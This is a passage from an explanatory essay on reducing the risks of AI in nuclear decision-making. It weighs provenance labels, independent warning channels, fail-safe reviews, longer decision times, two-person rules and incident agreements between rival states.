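Shanahan and Dumbacher both want officials to know when AI has shaped an assessment. Labels are easy to add, but people have to keep them attached. Suppose staff keep the label nine times out of ten when they rewrite an assessment or pass it on. After five such steps, the chance that the label survives is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent of assessments would be worse than if the office had no labelling rule, because readers would take the missing label as a sign that no AI was involved.

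If AI had touched nearly every report, an officer would also learn almost nothing from a label saying so. A record of what the model did and which original sources it used would be more useful, because the officer could check those sources or notice that two summaries came from the same photograph. Keeping such a record takes more work, and an officer in a hurry might not read it.

An independent warning channel would bypass the learned models, much as direct sensor data bypassed NORAD's computers in 1979. The government would have to pay for separate equipment and for officers who practised reading the data unaided, since people lose skills they never use.

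Someone would also have to decide in advance what to do when the two channels disagreed. Requiring both to report an attack would again reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks. The channels might be less independent than they looked, because two teams with separate equipment could both have read the same exaggerated threat estimate.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review independently examines how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues cite an American review from 2022 as an example. In her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct new reviews that account for AI.

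Such a review could trace where AI-generated information enters nuclear decisions, perhaps for the first time. It would need people who understand both subjects, but Williams writes that the builders of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. The reviewers would also need access to intelligence agencies that do not consider themselves part of the nuclear system and might not want to cooperate.

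Even a thorough review goes out of date. If a supplier updated a model every month and reviewers returned every five years, they would examine one version in 60. Kimball's proposal for regular reports and independent audits would help if auditors could require a new test after a major update. The results would mostly be secret, so a review might make a country safer without reassuring its rivals.

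### More time to decide

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly calls on nuclear-armed states to extend decision times, lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning. These changes would reduce both the need for AI and the danger of relying on it. A president with several hours could ask where a summary came from, have an analyst look at the photograph, and wait for the radars. Labels and independent channels would also be more useful, because people would have time to act on them.

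States with vulnerable weapons would sacrifice the most to gain time. The United States would have to give up launch on warning, which Chambers and colleagues want to keep as a deterrent. Pakistan cannot move further away from India, so its leaders could gain time only by deciding to absorb a first strike. Governments could also waste the extra time. If staff used it to generate more summaries, the president might have more to read without being any surer of what was true.

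*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), which came out of a meeting in Chicago of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, calls for longer decision times and, in the text that Angry Planet quotes, for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. Requiring a second person would guard against a leader who was irrational or had believed a fake video. It would help less if both people had read the same faulty assessment, and it could delay retaliation if one of them were dead or out of reach.

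### Agreements between rivals

Confidence-building measures include sharing information, giving notice of military activities and agreeing on rules of conduct. They are less formal than arms control treaties and can work between states that distrust each other, because both sides want to avoid an accidental war. They address the fear of rivals most directly.

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he thinks only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and tell each other about accidents. Su and colleagues suggest adapting existing crisis hotlines and starting with safe conduct under the sea, where uncrewed vehicles could run into submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

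These measures carry risks, because a state that explained how its system worked might help a rival improve its own or find a weakness. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would make a rival's systems safer without making them more capable, as coded locks do by preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but he admits that nobody knows how to do this for AI. The states least sure of their second strike, which he expects to take the greatest risks, might also be the least willing to sign.

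An incident agreement would work best in peacetime. A captain who sees another ship turn towards his own can tell whether it is following the rules, but outsiders can't tell whether a drone attacked because of a software fault or on a commander's orders. During a crisis, a government that received a message blaming the software would have to decide whether to believe it, and a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same message.
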